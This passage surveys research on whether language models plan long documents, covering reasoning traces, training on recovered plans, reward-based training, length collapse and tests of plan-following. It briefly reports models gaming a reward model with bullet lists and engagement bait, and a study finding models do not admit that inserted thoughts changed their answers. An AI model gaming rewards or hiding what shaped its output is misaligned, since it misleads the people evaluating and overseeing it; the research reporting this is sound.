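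Users of these models have little reason to add "think step by step" to a prompt. Asking for an outline can still be worthwhile, because the reasoning trace may not contain one and the user can correct an outline before the model writes the report.

Outsiders often can't see the full trace. Anthropic and Google charge developers for all of it but return at most a summary, so open models are easier to study.

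### When the leading models think

Developers can choose how much these models think. The table gives the default levels from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Google's guide to the Gemini 3 series. Chat apps may use other settings.

| Model | Default level | Can a developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
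| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal | Not completely |

GPT-6 Astra can't run without thinking either. Its thinking levels run from low to max, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. The comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists adaptive thinking for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 too, but labels it "always on" only for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

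Even when thinking is "always on", Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much, so some answers start without a trace. In a general guide that predates Fable 5.2, Anthropic states that Claude almost always thinks at high effort, may skip thinking for simple queries at medium effort, and skips it for simple tasks at low effort. Gemini models also adjust their thinking to the request, and at the minimal level they skip it for most queries. Google lists fact lookup as an example of a task that needs no thinking.

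At their default settings, most of these models will very likely write a trace before a 3,000-word report, since it is not a simple query. An instruction in the prompt may not prevent this. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests the same line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Studying direct writing therefore requires a model whose thinking can be switched off. One candidate is GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends for drafting and revising text.

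Thinking also uses some of the tokens available for the document. In Claude, the trace and the answer share one limit on output tokens, and Google suggests restricting thinking when a developer wants an especially long answer.

### Fine-tuning on plans recovered from finished texts

To teach a model by example how to plan, developers need plans paired with good documents. Writers seldom publish their outlines, so researchers have inferred plans from finished texts.

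In *Integrating Planning into Single-Turn Long-Form Text Generation*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Ultra extract a summary, an outline and the key information from existing articles. They then fine-tuned Gemini Pro to write news reports about scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. They trained one version on articles alone and another on a mixture of two tasks, writing the article directly and writing the plan followed by the article. Each task had its own instruction, so they could later request either kind of output. The table shows how much the wording of the models' articles overlapped with that of the human-written ones (ROUGE-1, where higher is better).

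| Fine-tuning | Output | Science news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Article | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| Articles only | Article | 46.7 | 42.6 |
| Articles and plans | Article | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| Articles and plans | Plan, then article | 49.4 | 47.1 |

About 70% of the improvement from adding plans remained when the model didn't write a plan. The improvement that remained could come from implicit planning or from a better template, as with the model that Lewenberg and colleagues trained on planned stories.

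Without this training, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to plan first lowered its score on science news from 43.9 to 40.6. After the model was fine-tuned on plans, writing one first raised its score slightly, from 46.3 to 46.5.

Liang and colleagues also had human experts rate organisation, which few experiments on planning do. The experts compared articles from models trained with and without plans, 50 pairs for each type of article. Neither model wrote a plan before these articles. On coherence and organisation, the experts preferred the science news articles from the model trained with plans 4.25 times as often as those from the other model. For Wikipedia articles, the ratio was only 1.10.

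Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, recovered whole reasoning traces instead of outlines. Given a request $x$ and a good text $y$, they searched for the trace $z$ that makes the text easiest for a model to predict:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

PPL is the perplexity of the text. The search has four steps:

1. A model drafts a trace that could have led to the text.
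2. The model rewrites one segment of the trace in several ways, with the text in view.
3. A program keeps whichever version of the segment gives the lowest perplexity. The original counts as a candidate, so the result never gets worse.
4. The program repeats this with other segments until the perplexity is low enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

If the text is a report that rejects the sea wall, a trace that includes "recommend against it because of the cost" makes an opening about the town's budget easier to predict. Copying the report into the trace would make the opening even easier to predict, so the researchers wrote the prompts to discourage copying. The trace is still a reconstruction that may not resemble the writer's own thinking, and it could lower the perplexity by revealing facts from the text without explaining their order.

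Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 of these traces, each paired with its text, and 17,000 other reasoning examples, mainly from maths, coding and science. The resulting model, DeepWriter-8B, scored 91.3 on LongBench-Write, a benchmark of writing tasks with a wide range of lengths. A version trained on the same texts but with the first drafts of the traces instead of the refined ones scored 83.2, so the quality of the trace seems to matter.

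The version trained without any of the writing examples scored 82.9. It lacked both the good texts and the traces, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning to think. A version trained on the same texts without the traces would have been a better control.

### Reinforcement learning on whole documents

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate plans that someone else chose. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own plans, and training reinforces those that lead to high-scoring documents.

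Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, began with the base version of Qwen2.5 32B. For each request, the model wrote a group of responses. A program then compared each response's score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If three responses score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their values of $A$ are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training makes the first response less likely and the third more likely, along with any traces that came before them.

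The overall score gave equal weight to three measures:

- **Length:** A request for a 3,000-word essay earns full marks between 2,700 and 3,300 words, and half marks at 1,350.
- **Writing quality:** A reward model, trained on human preferences between texts, rates fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- **Format:** The response must have the required parts. The model also loses marks for repetition, which would otherwise be an easy way to reach the target length.

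The researchers trained one version to answer directly and another to think first. Their prompt for the thinking version asked for "detailed planning and structural design" in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to outline without being told to.

Early in training, the thinking version scored close to zero on writing quality, below the direct version, while it was still learning to separate the trace from the answer. It later overtook the direct version, but the size of its final lead depended heavily on the benchmark.

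| Benchmark | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Write (Elo rating) | 668 | 1,221 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 8.04 | 8.12 |

An Elo rating is based on wins and losses in paired comparisons. On the usual scale, a gap of 553 points would give the thinking version a 96% chance of beating the direct version. Here, however, both were compared with six other models instead of with each other. On WritingBench, the difference was only 1%.

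The benchmarks differ in ways that could explain much of this. In Arena-Write, the judge picks the better of two texts or declares a tie, so a small but consistent advantage can win many comparisons. 40% of its tasks call for more than 2,000 words. In WritingBench, a model scores each text separately, and most of the strong models in the study score between 7.9 and 8.7. The Arena-Write judge was Qwen2.5 72B, which the researchers also used to build their reward model, so part of the gap may reflect how well each version learned to produce text that Qwen rates highly.

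During training, the traces grew longer and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point the model is drafting whole paragraphs in the trace, which uses space without improving the text much. In maths, however, models can keep benefiting from longer traces. This fits the earlier point that a report needs fewer interdependent steps than a maths problem.

### How learned plans change

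Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared thinking with direct answers under closely matched conditions. They fine-tuned small models on responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without a written thinking trace, then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real user requests, using the same reward model. The table gives the direct version's score first, then the thinking version's.

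| Starting model | Chat | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 |

Thinking improved chat in all four cases. It improved creative writing in three, with smaller or less consistent gains, and made one model's creative writing worse.

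Reinforcement learning also changed how the best model planned. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare that model's traces from before and after this stage on 1,024 user requests. Before reinforcement learning, the model often started with a hierarchy of sections and subsections, then followed a checklist. Afterwards, it tended to list the constraints and subtopics first, group related ideas, and then plan the details. It also went back to refine earlier parts of the plan.

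For the sea-wall report, a model using the earlier style might start with the headings "Introduction, background, options, recommendation" and then look for something to put under each. In the later style, a model might start with the word limit, the nine years of budget and the damage at the pumping station, and arrange the sections around them, which is more likely to produce a structure that fits the argument.

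The researchers did not measure whether the order of the finished texts changed in this way, or test whether the new planning style caused the higher scores. Training on a reward model also poses risks for structure. When Bhaskar and colleagues looked for ways the models exploited the reward, they found that the direct models overused surface features such as bullet lists, while the thinking models used subtler tricks such as engagement bait.

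### Small gains in writing quality

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking helps models less with writing than with maths, and that reasoning models don't write far better than their counterparts that answer directly. It compared three pairs of models on two writing benchmarks and two sets of maths problems. Each cell in the table gives the score without thinking and then with it.

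| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 → 71.8 | 78.2 → 79.1 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
| HelloBench | 71.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 77.4 → 78.0 |
| MATH500 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 92.2 → 98.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 → 67.3 | 24.6 → 73.9 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

The writing scores rose by 0.3% to 1.2%, while the scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition, doubled or tripled. Percentages exaggerate the contrast because the AIME scores started low. But MATH500 scores started higher than the writing scores and still rose by 7% to 11%, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the small gains in writing. A model judge's rating is also a different kind of measurement from the share of correct answers, and it may miss real improvements in a text.

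Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the patterns in the models' thinking traces. In maths, checking an answer and backing out of a failed attempt often helped. In writing, the models mostly set subgoals and did very little checking or backtracking. This is fairly direct evidence that thinking models plan their writing without a separate request for an outline. But a subgoal can be as simple as "make the tone formal", so the labels don't show how often the traces contained an ordered list of sections.

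The researchers suspected that the missing checks limited the gains. They created traces in which a model drafts a text, finds a fault and revises it, and kept only revisions that a judge scored higher than the previous draft. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on these traces raised its WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7. A comparison model trained to imitate another model's responses (distillation) reached 78.8. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on revisions scored 83.8 and the distilled model 80.2. Revision therefore seems to help, but most of the gain from fine-tuning didn't depend on it.

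### Length collapse

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *IS-CoT*, report larger benefits from thinking, but they measured length as well as quality. For a target length $l$ and an actual length $l'$, their length score is

$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{l'/l - 1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l' > l \\[2ex] 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{l/l' - 1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l' \le l \end{cases}$$

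If a user asks for 4,000 words and the model writes 2,000, then $l/l' = 2$ and the score is $100 \times (1 - 1/2) = 50$. If the model writes 8,000 words, the score is 67, so a text half as long as requested loses more points than one twice as long. The score reaches zero at a third of the requested length or at four times that length.

In their first experiment, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 30 prompts at each of five target lengths, from 500 to 32,000 words. Average quality fell by only 5.8 points over that range, but the length score fell much further:

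| Target length | Average length score |
|---|---|
| 500 words | About 84 |
| 2,000 words | About 64 |
| 8,000 words | 15 |
| 16,000 and 32,000 words | Below 10 |

(The first two figures follow from the drops that Sun and colleagues report. They give the size of the collapse as 68.5 points, which is possible only if they measured it from 500 words.)

They call this steep fall between 2,000 and 8,000 words "length collapse". A single text that stopped after about 3,000 words would score 15 at the 8,000-word target.

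Sun and colleagues attribute the collapse to an initial plan that guides the model less and less as the text grows. That can't be the whole explanation, because only DeepSeek-R1 had a thinking phase, and the other three models had no written plan whose influence could fade. A limit on how much a model tends to write would produce a similar curve. For example, a model that never writes more than 2,000 words would score 100 at a target of 2,000, 50 at 4,000, and zero at 6,000 or above, however well it planned.

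DeepSeek-R1 had the best scores for both quality and length in this experiment, so the researchers then compared small models with and without thinking, using one pair each from the Qwen3, Llama and GLM families. In every pair, the thinking model scored higher on both measures. The average gain was 14.6 points for the Llama pair and 9.2 for the GLM pair.

Thinking did not prevent the decline at longer lengths. Even for the best thinking model, from the Qwen3 family, the quality score fell by 10.9 points and the length score by 13.5 as the target length grew. Sun and colleagues try to remedy this by having the model plan again between sections.

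### Why the two studies differ

Liu and colleagues found small gains and Sun and colleagues found larger ones, but the results are compatible because the two studies used different measures, text lengths and pairs of models.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 illustrate the first two differences. R1 is a reasoning model built on V3's base model, and Sun and colleagues tested both on LongBench-Write. Each cell gives V3's score and then R1's.

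| Requested length | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 90.7 → 81.3 | 90.6 → 90.8 |
| 500 to 2,000 words | 81.2 → 80.0 | 88.6 → 88.0 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 words | 35.6 → 81.3 | 85.8 → 87.5 |
| 4,000 to 20,000 words | 17.2 → 54.6 | 82.7 → 87.0 |

Overall, R1's quality score was only one point higher than V3's, close to the small difference Liu and colleagues found between later versions of the same models. R1's length score was 12.6 points higher, entirely because of requests for more than 2,000 words. For texts of under 500 words, R1 followed the requested length less closely than V3. A study that measures only quality, or mostly uses short texts, would miss most of R1's advantage.

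The same model's score can vary widely with the measure used. DeepWriter-8B scored 91.3 on LongBench-Write when Wang and colleagues tested it, but below 62 when Sun and colleagues tested it and based half of the score on length. The two teams also used different judges, which accounts for part of the difference.

Most thinking models differ from their direct counterparts in more than whether they think, so the choice of pairs matters. The thinking model in Sun and colleagues' Llama pair was trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, while its counterpart received Meta's ordinary instruction tuning. Some of the 14.6-point gain may therefore come from better training examples rather than from thinking. On Bhaskar and colleagues' tests of chat and creative writing, the same thinking model scored slightly lower than its counterpart on average (19.9 compared with 21.3).

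Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their Qwen3 8B comparison by using the same weights and changing only the system prompt to switch thinking on or off. Thinking raised scores by just 0.6 and 0.3 points. This is the best available estimate of what thinking by itself adds to judged writing quality, though it comes from one small model.

A model can also learn to write at length without thinking first. Qwen3 235B Instruct, which has no thinking phase, scored 87.2 overall in Sun and colleagues' tests, compared with 81.9 for DeepSeek-R1, which has one. Qwen3's length score was 93.7 for requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words. Reaching 3,000 words is therefore not evidence that a model planned its report, and the length score doesn't depend on the order of the sections.

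## Whether the finished document follows the plan

A written plan can improve a document's structure only if the model follows it. Measurements so far suggest that models follow their plans only partly, and less closely as a long text goes on. Most of these measurements compare the plan with the text, but a good match doesn't prove that the plan shaped the text. Replacing the plan and checking how the text changes would be a stronger test, but no one appears to have published such a test for prose outlines.

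### How researchers measure plan-following

A document can follow its plan in some respects and not in others. Suppose the outline for the sea-wall report lists the cost of the wall (900 words), past floods (600), moving the pumping station (900) and a recommendation (600). The model covers all four topics, but it puts the floods before the cost and spends only 300 words on the pumping station. Five of the six pairs of topics are still in the planned order, but one section is a third of its planned length.

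Researchers usually have a language model combine such judgements into one score. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade each paragraph from 0 to 5 for how well it fitted its section title and the outline. They averaged this with grades for coherence and relevance, and used the result as the reward in reinforcement learning. The training raised Qwen3 32B's score on a benchmark of research reports from 35.85 to 38.84, but only to 36.36 when they left out the plan-following grade. Rewarding plan-following therefore seems to help, although leaving out either of the other grades lowered the score more. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the final reports, so the gain may partly reflect how that model grades.

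A report can also score high without following its outline. Almost any policy report fits the outline "introduction, background, options, recommendation", and a model would probably write in that order anyway. One check is to score the report against an outline from another run of the same prompt. If it matches both outlines equally well, the score is not evidence that it follows its own. Even a closer match to its own outline could have another cause. If the model's hidden states already encode a preference for one recommendation, that preference could shape both the outline and the report.

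### Plan-following over a whole book

The experiments of *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* measured plan-following chapter by chapter. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books, along with plans that other models had derived from them. The trained model writes a book in this order:

1. A short preview of the book.
2. A plan for the whole book.
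3. A plan for the first chapter, then the chapter itself.
4. For each later chapter, a plan, a breakdown into scenes, and the text.

The researchers used 240 prompts for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction. They rated how well each chapter followed its own plan on a scale from 1 to 7, then converted the ratings so that 1 became 0% and 7 became 100%. A score of 73.1% therefore means a rating of about 5.4, not that 73.1% of the planned events appeared.

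| Chapter | Average score | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73.1% | 5.4 |
| Second | 65.4% | 4.9 |
| Lowest-scoring position | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Last one evaluated | 50.8% | 4.0 |

After the second chapter, the scores fluctuated but tended to fall. The researchers consider this level of plan-following too low for reliable book-length writing.

They attribute the drop after the first chapter partly to the order of the steps. The model derives the first chapter's plan directly from the book plan and writes that chapter before it plans the others. They suggest the later decline occurs because plans lose influence as the context grows.

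The order of the steps doesn't fully explain the first drop. Each score compares a chapter with its own plan, so a chapter could score highly even if its plan suited the book badly. The amount of earlier story in the context grows with each chapter, and this may make the next chapter follow its plan less closely. A growing distance in the text between each plan and its chapter is an unlikely cause, since in the training examples the plan for a later chapter comes shortly before its text. The late averages may also come from a different mix of books, because only long books have late chapters.

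In typical cases, about half of the model's attention stayed within the current chapter, and the rest went to plans and other earlier text. The plans still received strong attention in later chapters, even though the model followed them less closely there. Attention to a plan is therefore poor evidence that the model is following it.

Some of the user's request was lost before the model wrote any prose. The table shows how well each stage reflected the one before it, on the same percentage scale.

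| Comparison | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Preview to book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Book plan to first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

The last row is hard to interpret, since a first chapter shouldn't carry out the plan for a whole book. The middle row is more worrying because it compares one plan with another. A model that plans in several stages can drop a requirement at any stage, and a chapter that follows its own plan perfectly won't restore it.

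### Planning again between sections

If an early plan loses its influence, a model could update it while writing. Sun and colleagues trained a model to do this, mainly to prevent length collapse, the sharp fall in length scores on long texts. Their method has four parts:

1. **Global plan:** The model lists the sections and gives each a length.
2. **Section plan:** It sets out the points and length of the next section.
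3. **Writing:** It writes that section.
4. **Reflection:** It checks the logic and the length so far, then adjusts the next section plan if necessary.

The model repeats the last three parts until the document is complete. Sun and colleagues taught it this cycle by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on about 5,000 examples written by two larger models. A program made the larger models continue whenever a text was too short, and the researchers kept only texts with a length score above 90.

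They also trained two reduced versions. One had section plans but no reflection, and the other had only the global plan. The last column of the table averages the length and quality scores over texts of all lengths.

| Version | Length score, 4,000–20,000 words | Quality score, 4,000–20,000 words | Overall, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before this training | 62.36 | 69.67 | 83.52 |
| Global plan only | 84.15 | 81.88 | 84.07 |
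| Global and section plans | 81.80 | 84.17 | 85.97 |
| Full cycle | 86.75 | 84.17 | 88.25 |

Interleaving, meaning section plans and reflection together, can claim only a small part of the gain in length score on the longest texts:

$$\frac{86.75 - 84.15}{86.75 - 62.36} = \frac{2.60}{24.39} \approx 11\%$$

The same calculation gives 16% of the gain in quality on these texts, but 88% of the overall gain across all lengths. The overall figure is high because training with only a global plan made the model worse at hitting some shorter targets. For requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words, its length score fell from 90.00 to 80.49, and the full cycle raised it to 87.68.

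Interleaving thus improved the length score least on the longest texts, where it would be expected to help most if its main benefit were to refresh a plan that loses influence as the text gets longer. On these texts, section plans without reflection gave a lower length score than the global plan alone (81.80 compared with 84.15). The benefit for length may come mostly from reflection, in which the model keeps a running word count. In one example, it recorded that it had written 120 of 800 words.

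The other 89% of the gain doesn't necessarily come from the global plan, because the version with only that plan had also trained on thousands of texts chosen for meeting their target length. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to train a version on the same texts without plans. The length and quality scores also don't show whether each section followed its plan.

### When better plans don't bring better documents

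If documents follow their plans, better plans should usually lead to better documents. Song examined this in the comparison of seven writing methods by scoring the outlines separately from the texts. Song then compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ methods, with no ties, it is

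$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. The correlation between overall outline quality and overall writing quality was 0.43. For matching pairs of narrower criteria, such as the consistency of the outline and the coherence of the text, it was between 0.45 and 0.58. Song concludes that outlining and writing need separate evaluation.

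The experiment is weak evidence for any particular correlation:

- Because the methods worked from existing texts, the judge rewarded outlines that matched the source, and an accurate summary isn't necessarily a good plan.
- The same model produced the outlines, wrote the texts and judged both.
- The writing scores come from only six source texts, while the main outline scores come from about 89.
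- All seven methods received outline scores, including the three that have no outline stage.

Song also gives two sets of average outline scores that disagree. CogWriter's outlines rank second in the set based on a few texts per method, but last in the set based on about 89. The correlation between outline scores and average scores for general writing quality is −0.29 with the smaller set and 0.57 with the larger one, so even its direction depends on which set is used.

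A low correlation wouldn't show that the texts didn't follow their outlines, either. A model might follow a good outline and still write dull prose, or make up for a poor one with lively scenes. Song did not measure how closely each text followed its outline.

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison. The system plans a report, researches and writes its sections separately, and then edits the result. The developers changed how the system planned and kept the later stages the same. They measured how much of the necessary content each plan covered, then scored each finished report.

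| Plan | Coverage of the plan | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | 53.76% | 81.67 |
| Merged from three plans | 60.47% | 85.13 |
| Merged, then revised once | 63.14% | 84.34 |
| Merged, then revised twice | 62.48% | 84.89 |

Merging three plans improved both the plan and the report. Revising the merged plan improved its coverage but did not improve the report. After one revision, reports met more of the user's explicit requirements but fewer of the implicit ones, possibly because the added points took attention away from others. The second revision reversed the loss, so the changes may be due to chance.

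The developers also traced one planned item into a finished report. They asked the system for a review of AI in portfolio management, and a reviewing step flagged that the plan left out "Deep Portfolio Theory", a method that learns portfolio weights from data. The system added the method to an existing section of the plan, and the final report contained a passage on it. This is consistent with the plan shaping the text, but without a report written from the unrevised plan, we can't tell whether the passage would have appeared anyway.

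### Replacing the plan with another text

In a substitution test, the experimenter keeps the request and the model the same, replaces the plan with another text, and measures how the finished document changes. Removing the plan is less informative because it also removes the extra tokens and any facts the model recalled while planning.

The clearest example comes from image generation. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) replaced the text that a model writes before generating an image. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's own reasoning raised the average score by 0.40, while filler of the same length lowered it by 0.05. One sentence from an unrelated language model, naming and briefly describing the subject, did about as well as the model's own reasoning with less than a quarter of the words. They conclude that the image generator uses the text to identify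 what to draw, rather than following it as a plan.

This result may not hold for documents. An image generator receives the plan as a description, and its training on captions may not have taught it to carry out a series of steps. A language model writes the plan and the document in the same context, so it can use the plan when writing every sentence.

The closest test with text uses lists. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a thought at the start of a model's reasoning trace, leaves the user's question unchanged, and checks whether an item that the model would normally list disappears. The inserted thoughts affect the answers, but the models don't acknowledge this when asked about the missing item. This shows that a written trace can affect which content a model includes, but not that an outline determines the order or proportions of a long document.

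A similar test for the sea-wall report could use several replacements for the model's own outline:

| Replacement | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Filler of the same length | Whether extra tokens help without a plan |
| An outline from another run of the same prompt | Whether the report follows the particular outline it receives |
| The same sections in a different order | Whether the outline sets the order of the report |
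| The same sections with the opposite verdict | Whether the earlier sections change to prepare for the new verdict |

Each replacement outline would need many runs, because reports written from the same outline also vary. If the model kept using its usual order when the outline gave a different one, its template would affect the structure more than the written plan. If it followed the new order and readers liked the report just as much, the plan would control the structure without necessarily improving it.

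### When a fixed plan does harm

Following a plan closely helps only if the plan is good, because the model carries the plan's mistakes into the text. One remedy is to repair the plan before writing, as the system in *Planning Beyond Text* does for film and drama scripts. It represents the plot as a network of events. Three language-model critics look for weaknesses in theme, characters and plot, and an editor then adds or changes events. A program rejects any edit that creates a causal loop or cuts an event off from the beginning or the ending.

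Scripts from repaired plans beat those from unrepaired plans in more than 80% of comparisons by a model judge. But the variety of word pairs in the scripts was greatest with a limit of three rounds of repair. With up to five rounds, variety was lower than with one, and the share of repairs that passed the checks had fallen from 96% to 83%. Five rounds also used about nine times as many tokens as one.

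Other faults in the plan become apparent only when the model starts writing. *Nomad* (2026) describes a system that explores data and writes reports on what it finds. In one report, the model left out a chart that was in the outline because its material didn't contain enough exact values to plot. This omission would lower a plan-following score, but including the chart might have meant inventing numbers.

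Plans for research reports can also become outdated while the system is still looking for sources. If it finds a new flood study after settling the outline of the sea-wall report, the outline may have no suitable place for the results. The system in *WebWeaver* (2025) keeps revising its outline during research. Over three rounds, a model judge's average score for the outlines rose from 81.9 to 92.3 on one benchmark and from 77.2 to 88.2 on another. However, the LongCat results show that a better plan doesn't always produce a better report.

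Constant replanning can also cause problems. In *ScaffoldAgent*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe "scaffold drift", in which each new source prompts another change until the outline has overlapping sections, misplaced topics and uneven detail. Their system can only split a section that is too broad, merge sections that overlap, or revise a weak section without moving it. After each change, it writes a trial passage and checks, among other things, whether the passage matches the section's purpose. It stops revising when further changes bring little improvement. The paper reports better results than existing research systems on two benchmarks.

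The trial passages are useful because a fault in an outline may not show until the model tries to write from it. Thinking models seldom look for such faults on their own, so Liu and colleagues added a training reward for the quality of a model's reflections. Even with this training, a model that does all its thinking before it starts the document can't revise its plan while writing.
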